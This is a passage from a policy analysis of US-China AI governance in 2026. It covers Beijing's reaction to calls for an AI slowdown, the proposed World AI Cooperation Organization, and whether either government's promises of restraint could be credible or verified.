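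It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate session. A commentary in Caixin by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still carried a note on 24 November saying the dialogue was due that month. Abiri thinks the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Discussing that would bring the talks much closer to restraint than an incident channel does, because governments would use the channel only after something had gone wrong.

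### "Fearmongering" and human control

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

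This seems inconsistent with Xi's remarks in Washington that same month, when he spoke of keeping AI under human control. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes Xi as taking "a more measured tone" at that summit than Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Amodei wanted both a global slowdown, which he said would require cooperation with China, and continued US restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so that the United States stayed ahead. He also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. The state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Guo was answering a question about the essay, so his remark may have been aimed more at the chip limits than at the slowdown.

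China has good reason to be suspicious of this combination because its models trail the best American ones by perhaps six months to a year. If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay behind for longer, and if the chip limits also remained, it would have little chance of catching up during the slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that when safety talks come with limits on computing power, the obvious question from Beijing's perspective is "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

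Still, Guo could have welcomed the slowdown and criticised only the chip limits, but he called instead for the "open and inclusive development of AI". A leadership that urgently wanted a pause would probably have used the opportunity, especially with three of the most powerful people in American AI asking for one and a summit less than two weeks away. His answer is moderate evidence that Beijing doesn't want a slowdown now, but weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that gave China something in return, such as looser chip limits, because nobody appears to have made one.

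Xi's phrase also commits him to less than it may seem to, because a government can insist on human control and still want its models to become more capable as quickly as possible, as long as people can switch them off. The Party may also value human control for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, since a system that its operators can't control can't be reliably censored.

Some people who have discussed loss of control in China found more interest than Guo's remark implies. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes six days of unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in April. The three American researchers concluded afterwards that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They had gone there to argue for one, so their optimism is not surprising. But the trip shows that these conversations can happen in China even while Beijing limits its own researchers' travel.

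### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing's main institutional proposal is a new body rather than a slowdown. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement at the World AI Conference in July 2026 to establish it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Its headquarters will tentatively be in Shanghai.

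The signatories have agreed to create an organisation, but public descriptions of it mention no limits on training or release, no inspections and no penalties. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't parties to it, so any rule it adopted would bind them only if Beijing wrote it into Chinese law. The organisation also couldn't bind countries that don't join. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

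The organisation could even make Beijing less willing to restrict its labs. Asia Times describes the countries that joined China at the conference as mainly from the Global South, where many governments want access to AI more than limits on it. In consultations before a UN meeting in Geneva that July, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most others put safety first. China can offer these governments strong models to download, run on their own machines and keep. If Beijing later stopped its labs from publishing weights, it would withdraw one of the main benefits of its leadership.

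This international body could eventually become useful for purposes its founders didn't emphasise, such as sharing test results or agreeing on how to report incidents. It would be much more useful for restraint if the United States joined.

### Would a promise to slow down be credible?

If Washington made a serious offer and Xi accepted, Beijing would seem well placed to keep its promise, having halted Ant's share sale and closed most of the tutoring industry. An American president would have to deal with companies that can sue and a Congress that may disagree. Under the executive order Trump signed in June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release.

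Government pressure that makes each lab slightly more likely to comply could make a slowdown much more likely to hold. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has six leading labs and one defector is enough to restart the race. If each lab independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all six comply is about 74%. If fear of the government raises each lab's chance to 99%, the chance that all six comply rises to about 94%.

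But the example assumes that the government wants to keep the promise. A government that can stop every lab can also let one continue in secret, or move its best engineers into a military institute. If the other country thinks there is more than a 22% chance of a secret state project, the overall chance of compliance falls back below 74%, and the advantage of commanding the labs is gone. Washington could run a secret project too, so this isn't a reason to trust China less than the United States. But if the main worry is the government, its control over companies adds little to the credibility of its promise.

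China also has few independent institutions that could expose a broken promise. Its courts rarely check the leadership and its press is censored, so outsiders would have to rely on leaks, as they do to learn about the travel limits. An engineer who revealed a secret training run would risk much more than losing their job, and probably couldn't leave the country first.

How easily outsiders could check a promise from Beijing depends on what it covers. If Beijing promised that no Chinese lab would publish weights above some level of hacking ability, foreign testers could check every release, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Any violation would be public and permanent, which is a good reason to keep the promise. A promise not to train such a model would be much harder to check, because the evidence would be inside Chinese data centres.

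A secret project of that size would need tens of thousands of chips, and Chinese labs are already short of them. Diverting them would probably delay some public models, and foreign analysts might notice. But Moonshot could also fall behind schedule because of the American chip rule of 16 November, so a delay would be weak evidence of a secret project. The chip limits may also be making it harder for Americans to estimate what Chinese labs can train, as the labs rely more on domestic chips. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it sells to China, but Huawei has no reason to tell the US government how many it makes.

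Asia Society describes what it calls an expertise-authority gap, in which the people who know how to test models are often not the people who can give orders. Since no Chinese agency has clear authority to evaluate frontier models, a foreign ministry official at talks in Geneva could sincerely agree to a limit that no one in Beijing knew how to measure.

The top leaders, who have overridden rivalry between agencies before, could fix this by choosing an evaluator and ordering the labs to cooperate. But they would have to do so before a promise took effect, and there is little sign that they have started. Whether Beijing creates an evaluator is therefore a better test of its intentions than another statement about human control.

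In the United States, too, the body with the most expertise in testing models, CAISI, can't block a release. In April the White House pushed out its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for a while. The Geneva talks didn't survive a change of president, and Chinese negotiators would have reason to wonder whether an American promise would survive even a change of staff.

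Chinese officials would also notice that the Commerce Department tightened its chip limits three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent then told CNBC that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and said this had nothing to do with the military agreement. The United States can keep the two subjects apart more easily because it is ahead. Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable" test of both sides' sincerity, and in Chinese eyes Washington is failing it.

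Since the two governments have little reason to trust each other, MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks shouldn't aim for a binding deal. They adopt a suggestion by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that the two countries take "parallel" steps. Each would share its tests and safeguards, then adopt whatever it thought worthwhile for its own reasons. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example, since neither side's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's.

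This approach avoids most of the credibility problem, because others don't need to watch a country that restrains itself for its own protection. It could plausibly lead to tests for hacking ability or rules on reporting incidents. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go further and place "some constraints on China's development of AI" along with modest ones on American capabilities. Beijing would probably not accept the larger share of the limits while it is behind.

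Parallel steps can't easily produce a long slowdown, though, because each government would have to think it worth slowing its own labs even if the other country's labs kept going. So far, both have acted as though it isn't worth it.
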